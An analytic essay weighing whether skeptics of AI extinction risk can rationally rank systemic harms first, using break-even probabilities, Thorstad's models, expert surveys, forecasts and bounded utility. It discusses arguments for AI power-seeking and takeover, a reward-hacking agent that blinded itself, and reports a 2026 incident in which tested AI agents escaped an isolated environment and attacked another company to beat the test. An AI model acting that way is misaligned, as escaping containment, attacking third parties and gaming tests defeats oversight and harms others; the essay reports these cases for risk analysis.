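The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was greater because only the last destroys humanity's whole future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction about most people, replacing the wars with unspecified catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of the world's population. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues classified participants who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

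Of the 257 British participants who saw the plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking, and 50 of those (23%) found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants saw versions in which the victims were zebras, or in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In another version, participants read a reminder that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. In the last, they read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way.

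| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good long-term future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

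Schubert and colleagues think people given the plain version focus on the victims and overlook the long term. They warn that the answers may not reflect considered views, and found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to call extinction uniquely bad. The sample in the last column is also small, with only 28 people answering the plain version. Still, the gap between 23% and 86% is wide enough to suggest that people who worry about extinction and people who don't may disagree about what it would destroy as well as how likely it is.

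The critic can accept all this. The break-even probability of 0.1% already leaves out future generations, so giving them no weight doesn't help the skeptic. To close the gap by the stakes alone, she could count extinction as a fiftieth as bad as 8 billion deaths. A few people might go that far. In one of Coleman and colleagues' American samples, about a quarter said extinction within the next hundred years would be neither good nor bad, and 6.5% said it would be good. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that billions of lives are at stake, so this is not their explanation.

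She could instead argue that systemic harms are fifty times worse than the 8 million deaths in the example. That would make them as bad as 400 million deaths, or a permanent loss of 5% of the value of everyone's life. This argument is more promising, because a surveillance state that covered much of the world might well do that much damage. But she would have to show that AI is likely to bring one about.

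### Stakes that shrink as the risk grows

The break-even formula treats the probability of extinction and the stakes as separate numbers, but they are connected for anyone who counts future generations. A species that faces a high risk in every century probably has few centuries left to lose. The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model he credits to Toby Ord.

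The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that humanity faces the same probability p of extinction in each century, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − p)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − p)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v × [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + …] = v × (1 − p) / p

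At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × p. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, v × (1 − p) / p. These add up to v / p, so the action is worth

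f × p × (v / p) = f × v

In Thorstad's paper, halving the risk of catastrophe is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Harris explains in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, that if the risk is high, the future is probably short and there is less to save, while if the risk is low, halving it removes only a small amount of risk.

For a funder who accepts this model, f is the marginal effect and v / p is the stakes. She compares f × v with what the same money would do about systemic harms. If those harms end within the century, p appears on neither side of the comparison, so a reader cannot infer from her ranking how likely she thinks extinction is.

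But the model also makes it harder for her to put systemic harms first. Suppose a century of human existence is worth about 8 billion lives. Removing a thousandth of this century's extinction risk is then worth 8 million lives, whatever the level of risk, whereas removing a thousandth of systemic harms as bad as 8 million deaths is worth only 8,000. Her case is stronger if the harms last. If they make every future century 1% worse, the total loss is 1% of the value of the future, which grows as the risk of extinction falls. But if the same fraction of either problem could be removed, reducing the systemic harms would be worth more only if p, the extinction risk per century, were below about 1%, so her ranking would again imply an upper limit on p.

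In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) disputes a different claim, that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than tackling problems such as poverty. His argument against that claim is strong. He examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could support 10^16 future lives if a population of one billion survived for a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, existential risk must be below about two in a million per century. Someone who thinks the risk is around 20% can't also multiply that risk by 10^16 lives unless she expects it to fall dramatically.

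Thorstad also points out that removing one danger leaves the others in place. One published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity program, which would cut biological risk by 1%, put the cost at between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the program reduces risk only in this century, the cost per year of life saved is between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best work on global health. The same correction applies to AI, since anyone who also fears nuclear war and engineered pandemics should expect less benefit from removing the risk from AI alone.

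Defenders of the astronomical claim can reply that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Surviving this century would then make a long, safe future possible. If the risk is 20% per century during two centuries of perils and 0.1% per century afterwards, *High risk, low reward* values a 10% cut in this century's risk at 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the perils last twenty centuries, these values drop to 0.4 and 3 centuries.

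Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. He argues that hopes of humanity growing wiser lack detail, and that settling other planets would do little in the near term against engineered diseases or misaligned AI. He thinks the best argument for such a fall comes from an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, but in that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas people who worry about extinction mostly blame new technology. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by managing the other risks. This is a large omission for this debate, because that possibility gives people who expect superintelligence, but not those who hold the normal-technology view, a reason to believe in a short time of perils.

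None of this applies to a critic who counts only people now alive. For that critic, extinction would mean 8 billion deaths whatever the risk in later centuries, so p doesn't cancel. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost for the sake of present people alone, and says his arguments do little to challenge those efforts.

### What the money would achieve

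The marginal effect of spending could explain more of the skeptic's ranking. She might think extinction quite likely but believe that nobody knows how to prevent it, just as a doctor may prioritize a treatable illness over a deadlier, untreatable one. For this alone to explain her ranking, she would have to believe that a dollar removes fifty times as large a share of systemic harms as of extinction risk.

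She might also think that attempts to prevent extinction would backfire. Thorstad notes that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because others could use the technology to steer one toward Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about nonproliferation in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. They add that centralized control encourages developers to give AI systems more autonomy and access to resources, which would make a system dangerous. If preventive work makes extinction more likely on balance, she can put systemic harms first however probable she thinks extinction is.

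The argument against licensing doesn't rule out other ways of reducing extinction risk. A funder who rejects licenses could still pay for research on detecting deception in AI systems, or for screening orders of synthetic DNA. To justify the ranking, the skeptic has to show that even the best available measure does little good. Narayanan and Kapoor would have trouble arguing this, because they consider deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem" that developers can address during development and deployment, and funding usually helps solve engineering problems. If they reply that companies will do this work anyway, they are again relying on a forecast that the remaining risk is low.

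Their better argument is that some defenses work against several dangers at once. Many of the measures they recommend against misuse, such as better cybersecurity and stronger protection for critical infrastructure, would also help against a misaligned system. They describe several kinds of policy as "no regret", meaning that they help however AI turns out, including support for a free press, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) responds similarly to the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It notes that greater investment could pay for work on both current and future problems.

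The break-even formula can take account of this overlap. Suppose that money spent on systemic harms also removes a share t of extinction risk, while the same money spent directly on extinction would remove a share r. The skeptic's ranking then requires

p ≤ (s × q × S) / ((r − t) × V)

If t is half of r, the break-even probability doubles. To raise it from 0.1% to 5%, t would have to be 98% of r, so work on systemic harms would have to prevent extinction almost as well as work designed to prevent it. A free press seems unlikely to do that. Some measures against systemic harms, such as promoting open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. For those that do, t is negative and the break-even probability falls. Research on controlling AI systems might also prevent some systemic harms, which would lower the break-even probability further.

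However, she can reach the factor of 50 by combining smaller factors. Suppose systemic harms are as bad as 40 million deaths instead of 8 million, which is equivalent to everyone permanently losing half a percent of the value of their life. Suppose also that money works five times as well against them, and that spending it this way also brings half the benefit of direct work on extinction. These changes multiply the break-even probability by 5, 5 and 2, to 5%. None of the three assumptions is outlandish, so a person can think extinction has a one in twenty chance and still rank systemic harms first. But the ranking fails at that credence if any of the three is wrong, so the critic can fairly ask her to defend them all.

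### Systemic harms that end in catastrophe

Systemic harms might also be existential risks themselves. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh objects to the usual practice of separating social risks from existential ones by how far they reach and whether society can recover from them. She describes an accumulative risk in which AI-driven disruptions leave democratic institutions, markets and social trust so fragile that a modest shock could set off failures that spread between systems and end in civilization's permanent collapse.

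In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also lead to an existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in capabilities or a hostile act by a machine. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people could lose influence over the institutions they rely on. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this would take substantial research, regulation and international coordination.

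*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may not hold, because AI development depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, and a society in serious decline might struggle to keep providing them. If progress stalled, people might have time to recover some of their influence.

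If either account is right, a skeptic can put systemic harms first without thinking extinction unlikely. If work on either risk would have the same marginal effect, she only needs to think that the chance of systemic harms ending in a catastrophe as bad as extinction is at least as high as the chance of AI killing everyone through misalignment or misuse. If she puts the chance of extinction by those routes at 5%, she must put the chance of a systemic catastrophe at 5% or more. If the two are separate paths, her total risk of catastrophe is then close to 10% or more. She therefore takes such a catastrophe seriously, as the critic wanted, and disagrees with the critic only about how it is likely to happen.

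Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on this explanation, since they think systemic harms are unlikely to be existential. They also say that Kasirzadeh's account depends largely on threat actors such as cyberattackers, whereas their own concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism." To defend their ranking to a reader who puts the probability of extinction at 5%, they would need to show that survivable harms are so large, and spending so much more effective against them than against extinction risk, that these harms should still rank higher. Their essay includes neither estimate.

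## Accepting the cap: how low skeptics and forecasters put the risk

The skeptic's most direct reply is to accept the cap that the critic says her ranking implies, and to say that her credence in extinction is below it. She then needs no unusual view about the value of lives or the effect of money, but she needs good reasons for the low number.

When pressed for a figure in 2021, Thorstad put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. LeCun has refused to give an exact number but has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, which implies a chance below about one in a million this century. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, has only called extinction "pretty unlikely", and he thinks AI has a fairly high chance of causing a disaster on the scale of COVID. Thorstad's figure implies 1,600 expected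 deaths in a population of 8 billion. If money works equally well against both problems, someone whose estimate is as low as Thorstad's or LeCun's can put systemic harms first even if those harms are only as bad as ten thousand deaths.

### Reasons for a low number

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives reasons to doubt the best-known argument that AI will take power from humanity. He uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which consists of six claims about the years to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and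 (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can multiply the six probabilities to get the overall risk. Giving each claim a 50% chance yields about 1.6%. If all six get the same probability, it has to be below about 46% for the overall risk to fall under 1%, and below about 32% for it to fall under 0.1%. A skeptic can therefore reach a low estimate through moderate doubts about all six claims, without finding any one of them absurd.

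Thorstad mainly disputes instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. He accepts that power is useful but denies that this determines what an agent will do. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

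Misalignment alone doesn't produce such agents. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. Researchers have documented worse failures. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad replies that such systems are very simple, and that language models understand what people want much better. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Alexander Turner and colleagues have also proved theorems meant to show that most goals favor keeping one's options open. Thorstad argues that these theorems don't show that agents would pursue power on a catastrophic scale.

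The distinction between finding power useful and seeking it regardless of the consequences is a good one, and it puts the burden of proof on people who predict a takeover. The exchange with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because a model can describe the right conduct in conversation and act differently when it has tools and a task. Even if the leading arguments for a catastrophe fail, the skeptic still needs an estimate of its probability, which might be 2% or one in five million. Thorstad's objections also concern only systems with dangerous goals of their own. When a person uses AI to design a pathogen, the person provides the motive, so the skeptic needs separate reasons to think that misuse won't kill everyone.

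Those reasons would probably start from how hard it is to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even an unprecedented global disaster need not cause extinction, because people live in many places and very different circumstances, and some may adapt. In one typical sequence, AI would have to set off a dangerous process with serious effects, those effects would have to spread, and attempts to intervene would have to fail. Civilization would then have to suffer a catastrophe from which too few people survived or recovered. Each step needs its own evidence, so proving that AI can do serious harm doesn't establish that it can complete the sequence. But Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that blocking one path may leave others open, and they don't estimate how likely any of them is.

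### Forecasts of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers took part alongside "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The participants wrote out the reasons for their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters and 3% among the 29 AI experts. The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction.

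The median superforecaster could therefore put systemic harms first if the break-even probability is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%. The median AI expert could not do so in either case. However, estimates varied widely within both groups. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and at least a quarter gave a figure close enough to zero to fall under either cap. The highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

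The end date also matters. For the period up to 2050, the superforecasters' median was 0.03%, which is below both caps. A skeptic could cite that figure if her priorities concern the next few decades, but she would then have to count only the systemic harms from the same period, which would also lower the break-even probability.

The tournament also gives a rough idea of how much informed people think the difficulty of killing everyone lowers the risk of extinction. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was about a sixth of their median for such a catastrophe, and the experts' was a quarter. These ratios are only a crude guide to what individuals believed, but they suggest that the physical obstacles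 to extinction reduce its probability by a factor of four to six. A skeptic who starts from a 10% chance of catastrophe needs a factor of 100 to reach a 0.1% chance of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Even the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, were slightly above 0.1%, although their figure for extinction alone might be lower. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

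Researchers who build AI systems give higher figures. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, published its fourth survey of them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, explains that the group collected the answers in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The general question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The writer Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%.

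About three-quarters of the respondents gave a probability at or above the higher break-even value of 1%. This is a problem for a skeptic who wants to accept the cap and defer to researchers, but she can raise two fair objections. First, the question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and someone could expect humans to lose control of their future without expecting them to die. Second, only about a tenth of the people invited replied. Of the 1,489 who answered one of three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, but they make up only about 4% of everyone AI Impacts invited. If people who worry about AI were much more likely to reply, the typical researcher might give a far lower figure.

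Estimates can vary greatly depending on who answers. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to a very similar question before the event began. In February 2026, organizers surveyed people due to attend a summit on existential risk, and the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. We can't assume that either group is typical, and the same caution applies to skeptics who cite one another.

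The Forecasting Research Institute's newest results come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Narayanan advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable, as he and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the estimates for two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI is merely a capable assistant to workers in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates are 5% and 10%.

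These estimates bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking even though they are not estimates of extinction, because the ranking places systemic harms above catastrophic risks in general. A catastrophe on this scale would kill at least 800 million people. Even at 2%, the figure for slow progress, the expected toll is at least 16 million, twice the 8 million deaths used as the example of systemic harm. A skeptic who accepted the panel's median would have to think systemic harms are worse than in that example, or easier to reduce than catastrophic risks, to keep ranking them first.

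| Who answered, and when | Outcome caused by AI | Median | Compared with caps of 0.1% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Above 0.1%, below 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Above both |
| Skeptical group, later study | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | Just above 0.1%, below 1% |
| Worried group, later study | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | Above both |
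| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 10% | Above both |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | Extinction would be lower |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | Extinction would be lower |

A newer project uses automated forecasters instead of a human panel. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that these forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These upper limits are compatible with almost any view of extinction risk, including LeCun's.

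Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of extinction are systematically too high. They argue that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A good track record would not reveal the exaggeration. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, the more accurate forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the other.

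The tournament supports their suspicion in one respect. When its organizers asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to one in 30 million. If trained forecasters are even slightly prone to the same effect, their percentages could be several times too high. It is easy to believe that the superforecasters' 0.38% is exaggerated almost fourfold, which would bring it down to 0.1%, but the researchers' 10% would have to be exaggerated a hundredfold to come down that far.

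The superforecasters' figure may now be too low. They gave it before the release of ChatGPT, when they saw only a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years sooner than the median expert did. Completing software tasks is very different from causing extinction, but anyone who thought the risk was small because powerful AI was distant has to reconsider it. Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe, since the tournament's experts who did better on short-term questions gave neither higher nor lower long-term risks than the other experts.

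### People who rank AI risks and also state probabilities

If the implied cap described how people think, those who rank extinction low among their worries would also give it a low probability. The AI Impacts survey is a partial test, because the same population of researchers answered questions about both their concerns and the probability of extinction. For the next thirty years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, and 77% were as concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% had this level of concern about authoritarian control of populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% had it about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

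So this group ranked misaligned AI well below disinformation and inequality, while its median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10%. Portfolio doesn't link each person's concerns to her probability. But if about 75% gave a probability of at least 1% and only 46% were seriously worried about misaligned AI, then at least 29% gave 1% or more without being seriously worried about it, assuming that the people who answered each question were alike. Some of them may fear that a terrorist will use AI to make a virus, so they don't necessarily rank extinction low, but many of the others probably do.

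Other surveys have similar results, though none measures exactly what the critic needs. In an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article, describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026. Most respondents said the major risks lie in how people use AI and in its effects on society. Yet 30.4% considered it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. The sample is small, and respondents could have used "plausible" for any probability from 1% upward.

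In a study with a more careful design, concern followed severity more closely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes how a team at MIT questioned 272 experts anonymously over three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's reasoning between rounds and could revise their answers. They named their top three concerns among 24 risks and estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, on 26.8% of the lists, followed by centralization of power on 23.5%. Both were also among the five risks the experts rated most severe.

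But probability alone didn't determine the experts' concerns. Inequality and unemployment, as well as environmental harm, remained more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe even with cost-effective countermeasures, yet none of these was among the five concerns that experts named most often. The study also counted outcomes far short of extinction as catastrophes, including a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, and damage to democracy on the scale of a civilization.

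Like Coleman and colleagues' surveys of the public, these results make it hard to infer that people think extinction is unlikely just because they rank it low. But someone who accepts the cap, gives extinction a 10% chance and ranks it below disinformation is either inconsistent or relying on one of the other explanations, such as a belief that disinformation is much easier to reduce.

### How confident the skeptic has to be

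Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking holds only if AI is normal technology. Let w be a person's credence that it is. Her overall probability of extinction is then

p = w × p(normal) + (1 − w) × p(not normal)

where p(normal) is the risk if the normal-technology view is right and p(not normal) is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the risk is close to zero if the view is right and 10% if it is wrong. To keep p at or below 1%, she must be at least 90% confident in the view. To keep it at or below 0.1%, she must be at least 99% confident.

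| Risk if the view is wrong | Confidence needed for a cap of 1% | Confidence needed for a cap of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 90% |
| 5% | 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.8% |

The table sets the risk at zero if the view is right, which favors the skeptic. If normal technology carried a 0.05% risk of extinction, perhaps through engineered pathogens, the skeptic would need 99.5% confidence in the view to meet a cap of 0.1% in the 10% case. If it carried more than 0.1%, no confidence level would be enough.

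People sometimes have good grounds for 90% confidence in a forecast about AI, but 99% is much harder to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would fail if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who gave that estimate any weight could hardly put the chance of strong AGI within ten years below 1%.

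The same survey also contains the best evidence on the other side. Researchers gave an even chance that automating every occupation would be possible by 2098, which is 56 years later than their answer to a question that seems almost the same. The survey's organizers can't fully explain the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor might say that people forecast more soberly when they think about actual jobs, and their view does depend on how slowly society adopts AI as well as on what laboratories can build. Anyone who trusts the later date can reasonably be more confident in the normal-technology view, though 99% confidence would still be a stretch.

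The expert panel's two scenarios give another way to fill in the formula. If a quarter of the catastrophes the panel had in mind ended in extinction, as the 2022 experts' medians suggest, extinction risk by 2100 would be 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. Both figures exceed a cap of 0.1%, so no weighting of the two scenarios would meet it. A cap of 1% would require at least 75% confidence in slow progress. This calculation is somewhat unfair to the skeptic, because the panel's slow scenario describes AI only up to 2030, and some of its 2% presumably comes from worlds where progress speeds up later. Still, it shows that a cap of 1% is much easier to accept than one of 0.1%.

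Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued more generally in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, most of the remaining risk may lie in the possibility that the argument is wrong, because mistakes in scientific work are far more common than one in a billion. Their main case was the safety of particle colliders.

Suppose a skeptic's reasoning leads her to Thorstad's estimate of one in five million. She is 98% sure that the reasoning is sound, and thinks the risk would be 5% if it weren't. The possibility of a mistake adds 2% × 5%, or 0.1%, to her estimate, which is 5,000 times her original figure and equal to the lower break-even value. Making her original argument more precise would hardly change the total. To lower it, she would have to become surer that the argument is sound, or find a second argument that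 holds even if the first fails.

The skeptic could object that this reasoning makes every imaginable disaster look dangerous, since the chance that governments are wrong to ignore alien invasions is surely also above one in a billion. But a disaster's overall probability also depends on how likely it would be if the argument against it were wrong, and there is little reason to expect an alien invasion even if the usual arguments against one are bad. People who reject the skeptic's arguments about AI often put the risk at 10% or more, so she would have to explain why those figures would be far too high even if her arguments were wrong.

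She could also point out that the worried side makes mistakes, but doubt changes a moderately large estimate much less than a tiny one. Someone whose argument gives a 10% risk, and who thinks the argument has an even chance of being worthless, should still put the risk at 5% or more. Doubt about a tiny estimate can multiply it by thousands.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In their 2024 essay, they quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that error in risk assessment "often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks", and call it a reasonable perspective. They add that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so the result has to be a guess. They also admit that if their own thesis is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. This admission also makes the cap harder for them to accept, because extinction is most likely if their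 view is completely wrong.

The two sides read the events of 2026 very differently. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber skills escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test worked and beat it (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, in Czech). The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says this is partly what people who fear a catastrophe have long worried about. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Among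 the skeptics, Harford calls the attack unsettling but asks what a sensible estimate of doom would look like, and complains that AI draws attention away from nuclear war and pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay on extinction probabilities that autumn and wrote that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

The attack is at least a problem for Thorstad's argument from what language models understand, because the agents broke into another company even though they could probably have explained why that was wrong. It is much weaker evidence about extinction risk, because breaking into a company to beat a test is far from accepting the end of human power, and even further from being able to cause it.

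For someone who accepts a cap of 0.1%, though, even weak evidence matters. Suppose she is 99% confident in the normal-technology view, puts the risk of extinction at 10% if that view is wrong, and thinks such an attack is twice as likely if it is wrong. Her confidence should fall to about 98%, and her probability of extinction should double to about 0.2%. Neither number should change if she thinks such attacks are equally likely whether the view is right or wrong. That is reasonable for now, since the view has always allowed for accidents, with companies learning from them. It would be much less reasonable if the attacks grew more serious after companies had strengthened their safeguards.

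## Bounded priorities: limits on the stakes or on the share of resources

If a skeptic's break-even probability for extinction is 0.1% and her credence has risen to 0.2%, she can no longer put systemic harms first. She can try to raise the break-even probability, rather than lower her credence, by limiting how much any one outcome counts. She can also limit the share of a budget that goes to any one risk, or divide the budget fairly between people with different values, so that the probability of extinction no longer determines how the money is split.

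### Limiting the stakes

Suppose she holds that no outcome can count as worse than 100 million deaths, however many people it kills. Systemic harms as bad as 8 million deaths would then be 8% as bad as extinction. If extra work had the same marginal effect on either problem, the break-even probability would rise from 0.1% to 8%. She could accept the 3% that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament and still put systemic harms first, but she couldn't do so if she accepted the 10% that AI researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey.

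Philosophers call this *bounded utility*. Few people would choose a limit of 100 million deaths for its own sake, and the usual argument for a limit starts from what happens without one. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. She dies that night after 50,000 swaps, which left her ticket with less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

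Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive features. It may be *timid*, which means that at some point even an enormous increase in the prize can't make up for a tiny loss of probability. It may be *reckless*, which means that for any sure thing, a minute chance of a big enough prize is better. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. For someone who maximizes expected value, being timid means putting an upper limit on value.

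Recklessness creates two serious problems, both of which a limit on value avoids. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and a reckless person would trade her winnings for another play no matter how much she had won. She would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good she could have for certain, which is the reasoning behind Pascal's wager.

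These are good reasons to have some limit, but they don't support one as low as 100 million deaths. A limit of 8 billion deaths, or of 8 billion billion, would deal with the Pascal and St Petersburg problems equally well. A limit of 8 billion leaves the break-even probability at 0.1% for a critic who counts only people now alive.

A limit of 8 billion lives helps against critics who count 10^16 future lives, because it raises their break-even probability from 8 in 10 billion to 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley give a political reason for stopping at about the same place. They argue that the case based on future generations "overshoots", since it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject such a policy. (Thorstad's model also lowers the stakes, but by predicting a short future for a species at high risk.) So the skeptic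 can resist the astronomical version of the objection with a fairly generous limit, but she needs one far below the number of people alive to resist the version that counts 8 billion deaths.

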